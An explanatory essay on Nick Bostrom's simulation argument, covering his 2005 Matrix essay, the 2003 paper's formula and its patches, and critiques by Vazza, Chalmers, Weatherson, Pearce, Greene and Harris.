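# Bostrom's "Why Make a Matrix? And Why You Might Be in One"

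## What the essay is and what it argues

In *Why Make a Matrix? And Why You Might Be in One* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our stage of development die out before their technology matures; almost none of the survivors want to build simulated worlds with conscious people in them; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in such a world. Bostrom, then at Oxford University, wrote this popular essay of a dozen pages for *More Matrix and Philosophy*, a collection that William Irwin edited for people who knew the *Matrix* films. The essay restates, without the mathematics, an argument he had published in an academic journal in 2003.

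### Pods, batteries and simulated brains

In *The Matrix* (1999), which the Wachowskis wrote and directed, a hacker called Neo discovers that the city around him is a computer program and his real body lies in a pod. Machines keep most of humanity in such pods, drawing power from their bodies and feeding their brains a simulated world so that nobody notices. Two sequels, *Reloaded* and *Revolutions*, followed in 2003. In *Reloaded*, Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix.

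Bostrom takes from the films the question of why anyone would make a Matrix, but rejects their answer, calling the use of human brains as batteries a "daft idea". He expands on this in a video transcribed by VoiceTube, saying that people consume more energy than they generate, better engines already exist, and nobody would keep a whole human organism for its waste heat.

He then makes a larger change, arguing that it would be more efficient to replace the brains with simulations of brains. In his version there are no pods, and the inhabitants are part of the program, like the streets and the sky. The change is easy to miss because he keeps using the word "Matrix", but his argument depends on it. The argument requires enormous numbers of simulated people, who require only computing power. If each inhabitant needed a living body, there could be no more inhabitants than bodies.

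In the essay, a Matrix is a computer-simulated world whose inhabitants, including their brains, are also simulated. The Architect is whoever builds and runs it.

Unlike people in pods, simulated brains might not be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right processes would be. This assumption, called substrate-independence, is that a mind depends on the pattern of processing, which silicon could carry out as well as nerve cells do. Bostrom covers it in one sentence, writing that many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe a sufficiently detailed brain simulation would be conscious.

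### From a draft at Yale to a book for film-goers

The argument is older than the essay. Bostrom had not seen *The Matrix* when he drafted his paper, according to Futurism's *Philosopher Hadn’t Seen “The Matrix” Before Publishing Simulation Hypothesis*, which draws on an interview he gave to Vulture. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, traces the idea to two separate lines of work. He was writing a doctoral thesis on observation selection effects, which concern how to reason from evidence that depends on someone being in a position to observe it, and he was also trying to work out what future technology could do. For a couple of years he tried a rudimentary version of the argument on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences, and they found it kind of interesting but moved on to other topics. Then one evening, walking to the gym at Yale, where he was a lecturer, he saw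 how to make it rigorous. He had the structure by the end of the workout and went to his office to write it up.

That draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), dates from May 2001 and was revised in November. Its abstract already contains the three possibilities, in the same words Bostrom still used in 2025. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the finished paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), in April 2003. A newspaper version, *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2003), appeared in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* on 16 May, the day after *The Matrix Reloaded* opened across the United States. In it, Bostrom called the film's power-plant scenario "ridiculous", named substrate-independence and told readers he would take it for granted. The 2005 essay was his second popular version.

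The essay opens with the films' puzzle and the suffering in the world, which Bostrom compares to the theologians' problem of evil, and considers motives an Architect might have. It then outlines the argument, discusses the engineering, and returns to the three possibilities in more detail. Bostrom next distinguishes the argument from the old philosophical worry about being a brain in a vat. He asks whether the inhabitants of a Matrix could tell they were in one and how they should live, and answers that, to a first approximation, they should live as they would anyway. He ends with Matrices inside Matrices.

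Many readers will have read only the extract published by the online magazine PopMatters as *Lead Us Not Into Speculation, Nor Excessive Computation*. George Reisch, who edited the book series, wrote its introduction, looking back on 2007. The extract leaves out the section on building a Matrix, which contains both the estimate of computing power and the sentence about consciousness. Reisch objects that Bostrom omits a "fourth possibility", that no amount of computing power could produce conscious artificial life. He is right about the extract. The full essay does state the assumption that rules this out, substrate-independence, but says very little about it. Reisch is also right that a reader who rejects this assumption can reject all three possibilities at once.

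### A sliver of computing power

Bostrom's argument starts with a technologically mature civilization, one that has most of the technology physical law allows. Such a civilization could build computers the size of planets. Bostrom estimates that one of these computers, using only mechanisms already known, could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its power. His 2003 academic paper calls such a civilization "posthuman" and a simulation on this scale an "ancestor-simulation". A civilization might build millions of these computers, so it could use a tiny fraction of its resources on Matrices and still create far more simulated people than ever lived in its own original history.

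The estimate assumes that a Matrix needs only enough detail to fool its inhabitants. Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate every atom in the world. If the book in the reader's hands is simulated, for example, the program only has to supply its look, weight, texture and a few other large-scale properties, because the reader has no idea what its individual atoms are doing. If the reader puts a page under a powerful microscope, the program can fill in more detail then. It can compress objects that nobody is perceiving even further. If an inhabitant notices a mistake, the Architect can rewind a few seconds and run the scene again, or erase the inhabitant's memory of it.

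Bostrom points out in the FAQ that video games already work somewhat like this. They draw what the player can see and often generate the landscape as the player reaches it. Simulating the inhabitants' brains also helps, because the Architect can read them to tell where someone is about to look.

### Whether the saving is enough

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza thinks the cost is fatal. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, started from two pieces of physics, a theoretical ceiling on how much information a region of space can hold and the minimum energy it takes to process a bit. He then priced three simulations:

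- The whole visible universe, down to the Planck length (the smallest length that present physics can make sense of). This takes more energy than the universe contains.
- The Earth alone at the same resolution. Just loading the starting state takes the energy one would get by converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster, and each step forward in time costs roughly as much again.
- The Earth at the coarsest resolution that experiments permit. Vazza set this limit from high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass right through the planet and that the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects. Loading the starting state now takes only about what the Sun radiates in two minutes. Running it is the trouble: a black hole working as the fastest computer physics allows would need geological ages to get through one simulated second.

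In the FAQ, Bostrom replies briefly that critics who assume a simulation would have to be "fully comprehensive" miss the point, and he gives Vazza as the example. This isn't quite fair to Vazza's third case, which leaves out most of the detail. But the reply still works against that case, because the Earth's whole interior is still simulated there at neutrino resolution all the time, while an Architect who fills in detail on demand would need to produce only what the detector records.

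Vazza briefly considered a simulation of brains alone. He found no obvious physical limit on simulating a single brain that hallucinates everything else. For many brains, he argued that a shared and consistent experience needs a consistent model of the world behind it, which must grow into a model of the Earth at very small scales as soon as people do experiments. Edge and Brown (2026) criticized Vazza's paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, in a commentary in the same journal. In their newsletter account of the exchange, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts this growth without demonstrating it. In their view, the world has to be consistent only where somebody checks. Vazza (2026) answered in a social media post that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics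 can test.

Bostrom and Vazza disagree about the resources needed to keep a simulation consistent. Bostrom recognized the difficulty early, and his 2001 draft allows an exception to simulating detail only on demand. People build devices, chiefly computers, that use unobserved microscopic events to get results they can check independently, so a simulator might have to run every computer on Earth continuously, down to its logic elements. He judged that this would take few resources by a mature civilization's standards, while Vazza thinks the general problem would take a prohibitive amount. Vazza's figures rule out brute-force simulation, but neither of them has calculated what it would take to keep billions of instruments and records in agreement, so it remains open whether the kind of simulation Bostrom describes is feasible.

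Vazza says his limits apply only to simulators whose universe has physics like ours, and Bostrom notes in the FAQ that the physics of a deeper level of reality might permit vastly more powerful computers. If so, we could still be in a simulation. But Bostrom's argument would still fail if simulating detail on demand turned out to take too much computing power, because it begins from what civilizations could build under the physics we know.

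### Three possibilities

Suppose mature civilizations can build Matrices. If a non-trivial fraction of the civilizations that reach roughly our level of technology go on to mature, and a non-trivial fraction of those put a non-negligible share of their resources into Matrices, then most people like us live in Matrices. For example, suppose that out of a thousand civilizations, a hundred mature and only ten of those build Matrices. If each of the ten runs a thousand Matrices, each with as many people as one original history, there are ten thousand simulated histories and a thousand unsimulated ones, so about ten people in eleven live in a Matrix. If each runs a million, only about one person in ten thousand lives outside one. Reisch compares this to e-mail, where a message picked at random is probably spam because spammers send so much of it.

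To avoid that result, one of the two suppositions has to fail. This gives Bostrom his three possibilities:

1. Almost every civilization like ours goes extinct before reaching technological maturity.
2. Almost every mature civilization lacks any interest in building Matrices.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in Matrices.

The second possibility requires what Bostrom elsewhere calls convergence, in which almost all mature civilizations end up alike in some respect, here in not building Matrices. If even one civilization in a thousand built them, it could build enough that people inside Matrices would far outnumber people outside.

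These claims are about civilizations and people in general, but the essay also states them about us: that our own species will almost certainly die out early, or that we are almost certainly in a Matrix. Applying each claim to us requires a further premise. For extinction, Bostrom's premise is that we seem to have no reason to think our civilization luckier than most at our stage. For the third possibility, it is what the 2003 paper calls the bland indifference principle: if a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you are in, you should believe to degree x that you are simulated.

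A civilization inside a Matrix might also mature and build Matrices of its own, creating several levels of simulation. The Architect in the basement level, the unsimulated reality, has to supply the computing power for every level above. If that power is limited, there may be only a few levels. In the FAQ, Bostrom adds that simulators could intervene whenever a simulated civilization began to use too much computing power, in which case most civilizations would live in simulations and never run any.

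The simulation argument concludes that at least one of the three possibilities is true, but not which one. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulation. A person can accept the argument and doubt the hypothesis, as Bostrom does in the essay, where he suggests a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of something like 0.2 in our being in a Matrix. He has not always helped readers keep the two apart. His newspaper article had a subtitle about why the probability of living in a Matrix "is Quite High". In the FAQ he reports that people who hear the argument often accept it immediately and say it is obvious which possibility is true, though they pick different ones.

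## The 2003 paper behind the essay, and what the essay leaves out

Bostrom says in the essay that the argument uses "some math and probability theory" and refers the reader to his 2003 paper for it. There isn't much math, but it shows how large the numbers have to be.

### The formula

Bostrom starts from three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to technological maturity.
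- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a mature civilization runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures.

Each ancestor-simulation runs up to maturity, so it contains about H people. For every civilization that reaches our level there are then, on average, H unsimulated people and f_P × N × H simulated ones. The fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, is

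f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

H is in every term and cancels. Bostrom then writes N as f_I × N_I, where f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations and N_I is the average number those civilizations run. This gives

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one. Suppose one civilization in ten matures, and interested civilizations run a million simulations each. If one mature civilization in a hundred is interested, the product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and about 99.9% of people are simulated. If only one in a hundred million is interested, the product is 0.001, and about 0.1% are. Bostrom argues that N_I is so large that the product can be small only if f_P or f_I is tiny. The three possibilities are therefore that f_P is close to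 0, f_I is close to 0, or f_sim is close to 1.

How close to 0 either fraction must be to keep f_sim from being close to 1 depends on N_I. Two moderately small fractions can also do this together. If one civilization in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, the product is 1 and half of all people are simulated. None of the three possibilities clearly holds in that case. With a billion simulations each, f_sim is back at 99.9%.

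The essay is imprecise on this point. Bostrom writes that if the first two possibilities are false, there are more people in Matrices than in "real worlds", and his third possibility is that we are "almost certainly" living in a Matrix. But "more" only requires a product above 1, which makes it more likely than not that a given person is simulated. A 99% probability requires a product of 99. Bostrom supplies the missing premise a few pages later, when he says that mature civilizations could create astronomical numbers of Matrices, so the fault is in the exposition, not the argument.

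### When civilizations differ in size

Cancelling H hides a mistake that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, pointed out that civilizations that mature might have far fewer people before maturing than other civilizations have in total. To adapt their example, suppose only two civilizations exist. In one, a hundred billion people live and die without reaching maturity. The other matures after only a million people have lived, and runs a thousand ancestor-simulations. The formula puts the simulated fraction at 99.8%. But there are a billion simulated people and a hundred billion unsimulated ones, so the true figure is about 1%. Half the civilizations matured, every mature one ran simulations, and almost nobody is simulated, so all three possibilities are false.

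Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. In one, they assume that these populations don't differ by an astronomically large factor, and show that a limit of one million is enough. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to violate the assumption. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take around 100 million years, which seems long enough for a species to die out or mature.

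The other repair uses what we know about our own place in history. It ranks the people in each history by how close they were born to the arrival of the first processor that ran at one megahertz. Each history that gets that far has exactly one person ranked, say, billionth, however many people it contains. If simulated histories vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, almost everyone with that rank is simulated, and the same holds for any other rank near the start of the computer age.

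*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* identifies errors in both repairs, which came to light in an attempt to write the arguments out in predicate logic. The paper proves corrected versions but concludes that these are much less impressive than the originals, which owed part of their force to vague words for size. That fits the half-simulated example above, since how striking the three possibilities are depends on the numbers behind "almost all" and "almost none".

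### Checking the computing estimate

Those numbers rest on Bostrom's figure of less than a millionth of a planet-sized computer's power for one second. He assumes this computer performs 10⁴² operations per second, a rough published estimate for a machine with the mass of a large planet. He gives two estimates for the human brain. The first is 10¹⁴ operations per second, scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function researchers had reproduced in silicon. The second is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire.

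In a footnote, he multiplies 100 billion humans by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the first three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, so the total should be about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. The journal version, printed under the title *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), has the same exponents.

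With the corrected figures, the retina-based estimate is still far less than a millionth of a second's computing. The synapse-based estimate is between 1.5 and 15 millionths, so the essay's "less than one millionth" is too low across that whole range. *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002) quotes an early draft with an even more optimistic figure, under a ten-millionth of a second.

None of this weakens the argument. Even at 15 millionths of a second per history, one such computer could run more than five billion histories a day. Bostrom says an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and he is right. The estimate covers only the brains, on the assumption that they would need most of the computing, and Vazza objects that simulating the world around them would take far more. But even if the world took a million times as much computing as the brains, one computer could still run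 over five thousand histories a day.

### Conscious computers

The 2003 paper has a section on substrate-independence, which Bostrom takes as given. The assumption requires only that copying a brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would produce experience. Chemicals smaller than a synapse can matter, as long as they affect experience only through their effect on the computation. The assumption doesn't have to be necessarily true, and it doesn't imply that anything that behaves like a human is conscious.

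The essay's conclusion depends on the assumption that computers can be conscious, which is easy to miss because the essay gives it only one sentence. In PopMatters, Reisch raised a "fourth possibility", that no computer is ever conscious. In that case, every civilization could mature and run a million simulations, and there would still be no simulated people to count in the formula.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the list of possibilities should be longer. He calls anything that would prevent simulated people from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones a "sim blocker". *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, lists Bostrom's two, extinction and choosing not to simulate, along with four others: intelligent simulated beings are impossible, conscious ones are impossible, simulations take too much computing power, or simulators deliberately avoid making conscious beings. In the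 *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he calls Bostrom's division between assumptions and possibilities "fairly arbitrary", since substrate-independence, which Bostrom assumes, is hardly obvious. He also considers the case where we are the only civilization of our kind in the galaxy and happen never to simulate anyone. That case requires only one civilization to fail or abstain, while Bostrom's first two possibilities require nearly all of them to.

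Chalmers's version is safer but less surprising. Bostrom's conclusion is interesting largely because it leaves so few ways out, and it leaves so few because he rules out the others by assumption.

Philosophers still disagree about how seriously to take the worry about consciousness. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that experience depends on specifically biological processes, such as the electrical oscillations that arise as ions cross the membranes of nerve cells. On this view, a computer could represent the oscillations without having any. Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer really affect one another, in patterns that can match those among neurons at some level of abstraction. They disagree about which level matters. Chalmers favors the more abstract one but allows that the biological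 view is a serious possibility.

Dainton, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, had already looked for a version of the argument that would work even if computers can't be conscious. He imagines implants that feed an ordinary human brain a complete artificial experience and temporarily replace its memories, so that someone in a later century could spend a day believing it was 2002. He counts days of experience instead of lives. Six billion people lived through 2002, or a little over two trillion days in total. If later people spent as many days in simulations of that year, a person experiencing 2002 would have an even chance of being in one.

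This gets around the limit of one inhabitant per body, because one body can live through many simulated days. But simulated days add up slowly. Ten billion people who each spent one day a year in a simulated 2002 would need about 220 years to match the number of days people lived in the real 2002, and they would have to do the same for 2003 and every other year. Dainton's version could make a simulated life a real possibility, but it seems unlikely to produce majorities of a thousand to one.

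### Which of these people are you?

Even if 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, you need the bland indifference principle to conclude that you are probably simulated too. Bostrom gives this principle its own section in the 2003 paper, but in the essay he only asks "where would you most likely be?" and leaves the reader to answer.

Bostrom's main support is an analogy. Suppose x% of the population carries a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", with no noticeable effect. If you have never had a genetic test, you should be x% confident that you carry it. The carriers all lead different lives from yours, but that doesn't matter, because the sequence has no connection to what a person's life is like. Bostrom says the same reasoning applies to being simulated, if we have no information that lets us predict how simulated and unsimulated experiences would differ. He adds that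 if everyone bet on being in the majority group, almost everyone would win.

The principle resembles a premise of the doomsday argument, the argument that humanity probably won't last very long, given our position among all humans who will ever live. Bostrom denies they are the same. In the doomsday argument, we reason as if we were a random sample from all people past, present and future, even though we know we live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only where we don't know which group we belong to.

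In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson, then at Brown University, attacked this step by asking what general rule could justify it. A rule that covered every property would be absurd, since you know whether you like spaghetti westerns whatever everyone else thinks of them. He then considered a rule that covers only properties you don't know whether you have, and invented such a property. He started with an experience so specific that almost certainly only you have had it, such as stubbing your toe in a particular way while listening to a particular recording. He defined a "suman" as either an unsimulated human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't.

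Hardly anyone has had the experience, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and if most people are simulated, most people are sumans. Under the rule, you should be confident both that you are simulated and that you are a suman. But a simulated suman never had the experience, and you know that you did. Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction can rule out "suman" without also ruling out "simulated".

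But the same trick works on Bostrom's gene, and nobody would conclude that the population figure is no guide to your own DNA. So the example shows that the rule needs limits, but it doesn't settle whether being simulated falls outside them. Weatherson's better point is that we have some biological grounds for thinking the genetic sequence has nothing to do with how a life feels, but no such grounds in the case of simulations. There, we merely lack a reason to think our experiences are likelier in one kind of person than in the other, which isn't a reason to think they are equally likely in both.

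This is correct, but the argument can hold even if our experiences are much likelier in an unsimulated person. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by a thousand to one, our experiences would have to be a thousand times likelier in an unsimulated person to make the odds even. One suggestion is that simulators would prefer interesting lives, so a dull life is evidence of being unsimulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, notes that Bostrom called such considerations "at best weak and speculative" in his 2005 reply to Weatherson.

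Weatherson's other objection is that our evidence may include more than our experiences. An unsimulated person sees a table, while a simulated person, on his view, sees no table. In a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), he notes that after four martinis you may be unable to tell how impaired you are, but it doesn't follow that you can't tell after two. Likewise, unsimulated people might be able to tell that they aren't simulated, even if simulated people can't tell that they are.

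Bostrom replied to Weatherson in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2005, addressing both the view that evidence can include things outside the mind and the "suman" type of example. He also insisted that the simulation argument is not a traditional skeptical argument, and he repeats the reason in the FAQ. A skeptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up, whereas Bostrom starts from our ordinary beliefs about the world and offers a specific empirical reason to revise them.

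In one of Chalmers's examples, you know that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are perfect holograms, and you happen to be looking at a real one. Even if the real zebra is part of your evidence, it would be unreasonable to be sure that it is real. Similarly, seeing a real table can't justify confidence that you are unsimulated once you accept that most people with experiences like yours are simulated. This seems right, and it also answers the martini comparison, because your reason for doubt is that most such people are simulated, not merely that you might be.

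Other philosophers reject this kind of reasoning altogether. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, with risk, where they are known. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality never dictates how to divide belief between possibilities that differ only in who or where one is. If they are right, Bostrom's three possibilities still stand as claims about civilizations and people in general, but you could conclude nothing about yourself from the third.

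### What follows, strictly

Chalmers also objects to the argument's logic in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Bostrom shows that either something prevents a simulated majority or most people are simulated. He also shows that if we knew most people were simulated, we should be confident that we are. It doesn't follow that either something prevents a simulated majority or we should be confident that we are simulated. Most people might be simulated without our having much reason to think so, and then neither alternative would be true.

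It does follow that we should be highly confident in the whole statement "either there is a sim blocker or we are simulated", and also that we are simulated on the supposition that there are no sim blockers. Bostrom's essay first gives the third possibility as our almost certainly living in a Matrix, which has the problem Chalmers raises. It later gives it as almost all people with our kind of experiences living in Matrices, which avoids that problem.

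### From ancestor-simulations to Matrices

The 2003 paper's formula counts ancestor-simulations, each with a full history's worth of people. The essay's Matrices can be almost anything, including alternative histories, works of art and holiday destinations. The broader range has an advantage, because people with experiences like ours could live in simulations that don't replay anyone's actual past, and Chalmers criticizes the formula for ignoring them. But it also weakens the step from "most people are simulated" to "you probably are". In the FAQ, Bostrom explains that he kept to ancestor-simulations in 2003 because the method is more solid there. It is less clear that indifference makes sense among observers who are very different from one another.

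Chalmers points out that a mature civilization might also make unsimulated beings with experiences like ours, such as robots, or living humans who re-enact history on other planets. Counting Matrices of every kind still leaves these beings out. If the civilization made enough of them, simulated people would not be the majority. Physical copies would presumably take far more resources than simulated ones, but this is another assumption, and neither of Bostrom's texts states it.

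| | 2003 paper | 2005 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Formula for the simulated fraction | Described in words |
| Dropped | Substrate-independence as an explicit assumption | A remark about what many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe |
| Dropped | Bland indifference principle, with a defense | A question to the reader |
| Kept | Three possibilities; planet-sized computer; detail on demand; simulations inside simulations | The same |
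| Broadened | Ancestor-simulations | Matrices of any kind |
| Added | Only passing remarks on motives | Historians, artists and tourists as possible customers |
| Added | No comparison with a brain in a vat | A section on the difference |
| Changed | Credence divided roughly evenly among the three | About 20% for living in a Matrix |

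## Why anyone would build such a world, and why almost everyone might decline

The third possibility requires somebody to want to build a great many Matrices that look like our world from the inside. Bostrom opens the essay with a reason to doubt that anybody would. Children die of AIDS, cancer patients live in unbearable pain, and people lose language after strokes, so one would think only a sadist could want a world with so much suffering. In the film, Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the Matrix, explains that the first version was a world without suffering and its inhabitants refused to accept it. Bostrom quotes this explanation but doesn't rely on it.

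### Suffering and the Architect

Bostrom's own answer borrows from theology. Suffering is strong evidence against a creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, because such a being could prevent it and would want to. An Architect need not be any of these things. Bostrom then asks readers whether they would build a Matrix like this one. Some readers would refuse, but many people don't share their scruples, and some of the worlds those people built might look like ours.

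This removes the conflict between our world's suffering and its having an Architect. It doesn't show that many Architects would make worlds like ours, and Bostrom's argument depends on how many simulated people are like us. The third possibility is about people with our kind of experiences, which the inhabitants of a paradise don't have, so a civilization that ran only paradises, even a billion of them, would add nobody to the count. But a mature civilization would have so much computing power that a few callous or careless builders could create most of the people like us who ever live.

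In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also mentions the reply that simulators might skip the painful stretches of a life and supply false memories of them, in which case nobody has ever suffered. He calls this farfetched and adds that you can take it seriously only while you aren't suffering.

Philosophers of religion have since used simulators to defend belief in God. Theists often explain human cruelty as a consequence of free will, but that doesn't explain natural evils such as earthquakes and childhood cancer. Dainton's *Natural evil* (2020) proposes that these also result from free choices, made by the fallible people who set up our simulation. In this account, God created only the basement level, which may contain far less natural evil. Bostrom summarizes Crummett (2021) as arguing that this avoids several difficulties of more traditional attempts to trace natural evil to somebody's free choice.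 The proposal doesn't depend on how many Matrices exist, but it gives people who don't already believe in God no reason to believe in an Architect.

### Historians, artists and tourists

The essay suggests several reasons someone might build a Matrix. Historians might re-create their species' past to find out what happened or what else could have happened. Napoleon may have conquered Europe in the Architect's world, and ours may be an experiment to see what would have happened if he had been defeated. Artists might make Matrices as people now make films and operas. A tourist industry might re-create interesting periods so that people could holiday there and meet the inhabitants.

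In December 2001, before the essay, someone on a mailing list asked why posthumans would run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom listed as possible motives curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to play a historically significant person, research into alternative histories, and providing a habitat for "diseased or uploaded people". In parentheses, he added a motive that the essay doesn't list. Someone might build simulations and reward virtue in them so that people could no longer be sure they weren't in one and would have an extra reason to act morally.

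Some of these motives would produce far more simulated people than others. The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few simulations. A researcher who wants to know what caused the war has to run a very large number with different starting conditions and look for trends.

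A holiday may not require many complete lives either. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. The simulation lasts a single night and contains only the people in or near the building. If the guest goes for a walk, the program might erase the partygoers and fill the street with new people.

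So historians matter most to the argument. Chalmers also relies on scientific motives when he answers Godfrey-Smith, who asked why anyone would create many simulated universes. Scientists could, for example, run universes with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. Chalmers accepts that ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh these motives.

### Reasons to decline

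Bostrom expects many Matrices only "if future people are anything like present people", and he gives reasons they might not be. Architects would presumably have improved their minds, and they might be superintelligent, with complete control over their mental states. They could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains' pleasure centers than by building a Matrix. Their science might be so advanced that they would learn little from simulating their past. They might also adopt ethical norms against building Matrices.

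The point about pleasure might remove the reason to build simulations for tourists, but it doesn't apply to people who want to make art or understand history. The point about science is harder to judge. Someone could know every law of nature and still not know what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, and perhaps nobody could work that out without simulating the decisions of many people in detail. If a sufficiently detailed brain simulation is conscious, as Bostrom assumes, historians who need that much detail would have to create conscious people. Rougher models might be good enough for most questions, though.

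David Pearce, in *Objections*, makes the ethical case against such simulations much more forcefully than Bostrom does. Pearce, who wants technology to abolish suffering, thinks the idea sounds plausible when described as "running an ancestor-simulation", but far less so when described as our descendants re-creating Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning many times over. He considers the reply that most people are glad to be alive, so an Architect might think the good justifies the bad. But the same computing power could run paradises instead. Pearce also expects smarter beings to have more empathy, because he regards failing to grasp what others feel as an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one.

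The argument from paradises works well against the idea that a benevolent Architect would build our world. It works less well if the builder is a historian, because a paradise wouldn't answer a historian's questions. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom doubted that creating a human race is wrong, since we tend to see great value in our own existence. He was comparing our world with no world, whereas Pearce compares it with a better one. Future ethicists could adopt either comparison.

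Pearce also argues that if posthuman motives are beyond our understanding, as some people say, we have no grounds for expecting posthumans to choose ancestor-simulations out of the immense range of things they could do. But a mature civilization doesn't have to choose, because it can do a great many things at once and Matrices would take only a tiny share of its computing power.

### The risk of a shutdown

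Greene argues that even people who badly want to build a Matrix have a reason to abstain, because a civilization that might itself be simulated risks destruction by building its first one. If simulated people run vast numbers of their own simulations, the demand on the basement computer can grow without limit, and today's programmers usually terminate such a program. An Architect could instead make the simulated computers fail, or make the people lose interest in building, but the simulation would then be of little use for studying history.

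Greene illustrates this with a computer scientist called Margaret, who writes a program to simulate her past life millions of times, with variations. To stop simulations piling up, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it and lets the others live a natural lifespan. The program is now finished, and Margaret knows she might be one of the copies.

Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is a copy. Not running it has a value of 0. The copies reason as the original does, so Margaret's choice is evidence of what the original chose. If she decides to run the program, the original probably did too, and she is probably a copy. Suppose that deciding to run it would make her 99% sure she is a copy. The expected value of running it is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98, so she should not run it.

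That calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which you evaluate an act by what you should expect once you know you have chosen it. In causal decision theory, only the act's effects count, and some versions give Margaret no stable answer. As she becomes more confident that she will run the program, she should become more confident that running it would kill her, but running it looks safer as she becomes more confident that she won't. If she refrains for reasons the original would share, she can infer that she probably isn't a copy.

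We know less than Margaret does about what our simulators would do, if we have any. Greene thinks this makes little difference, because a shutdown would be so much worse than losing some research. He says that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a catastrophe, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, turns this risk into an argument that the second possibility is true:

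1. Suppose that mature civilizations do build Matrices. The inhabitants have no obvious reason to be less able or less willing to build than their makers were, so levels multiply, and each level has far more people than the one below.
2. The basement has finite computing power, so this can't go on forever. Eventually somebody starts one simulation too many, which Harris calls a "back-breaking simulation".
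3. The failure would probably have limited consequences in the basement, but it could wipe out everyone whose world depended on the overloaded computer.
4. Civilizations don't know whether they are in the basement, so they all have a reason of self-preservation not to build.
5. Mature civilizations are therefore unlikely to build Matrices with conscious inhabitants.

An obvious objection to step 4 is that the limit may be far off, so no one civilization has reason to expect its own Matrix to overload the computer. Harris replies that if this reasoning reassures one civilization, it should reassure all of them, including those near the limit. A civilization can also cause the overload indirectly, when the people it simulates build Matrices of their own. And Architects at lower levels, worried about their own survival, may terminate any simulation that starts building a Matrix, long before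 the computer runs out of computing power.

Harris also considers how reckless people have been about nuclear weapons and the climate. He blames this largely on ignorance and on prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves every country worse off when they all do it. With simulated worlds, by contrast, each party has strong reasons to hold back whatever the others do. He adds that a civilization could probably get the same information from simulations that need fewer resources, with shorter histories and no conscious people.

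But the argument may undermine itself. If fear stops almost every civilization from building simulations, almost nobody is simulated, and the fear is nearly groundless. A civilization that understood this could build one at little risk. Harris notes the irony that being unable to rule out the simulation hypothesis adds to the case against it, but the problem is more serious, because fear can keep civilizations from building only if they go on treating a very small chance of a shutdown as decisive. Some surely would, but the second possibility requires nearly all of them to.

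### How many must abstain

Bostrom similarly writes in a comment on his website that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of mature civilizations care more about creating simulations than about reducing their own risk. The same holds if a few members of these civilizations occasionally run simulations against everyone else's interests.

The second possibility requires mature civilizations to converge. According to the 2003 paper, virtually all of them must abstain from running ancestor-simulations, and must also either lack individuals with the wish and the means to run them or have laws that reliably stop those individuals. An ethical consensus isn't enough unless society can enforce it. Bostrom concludes that if this possibility is true, mature societies must be very unlike ours, with no fairly rich, independent people who have the full range of human desires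 and are free to act on them. He made much the same point to general readers in his newspaper article.

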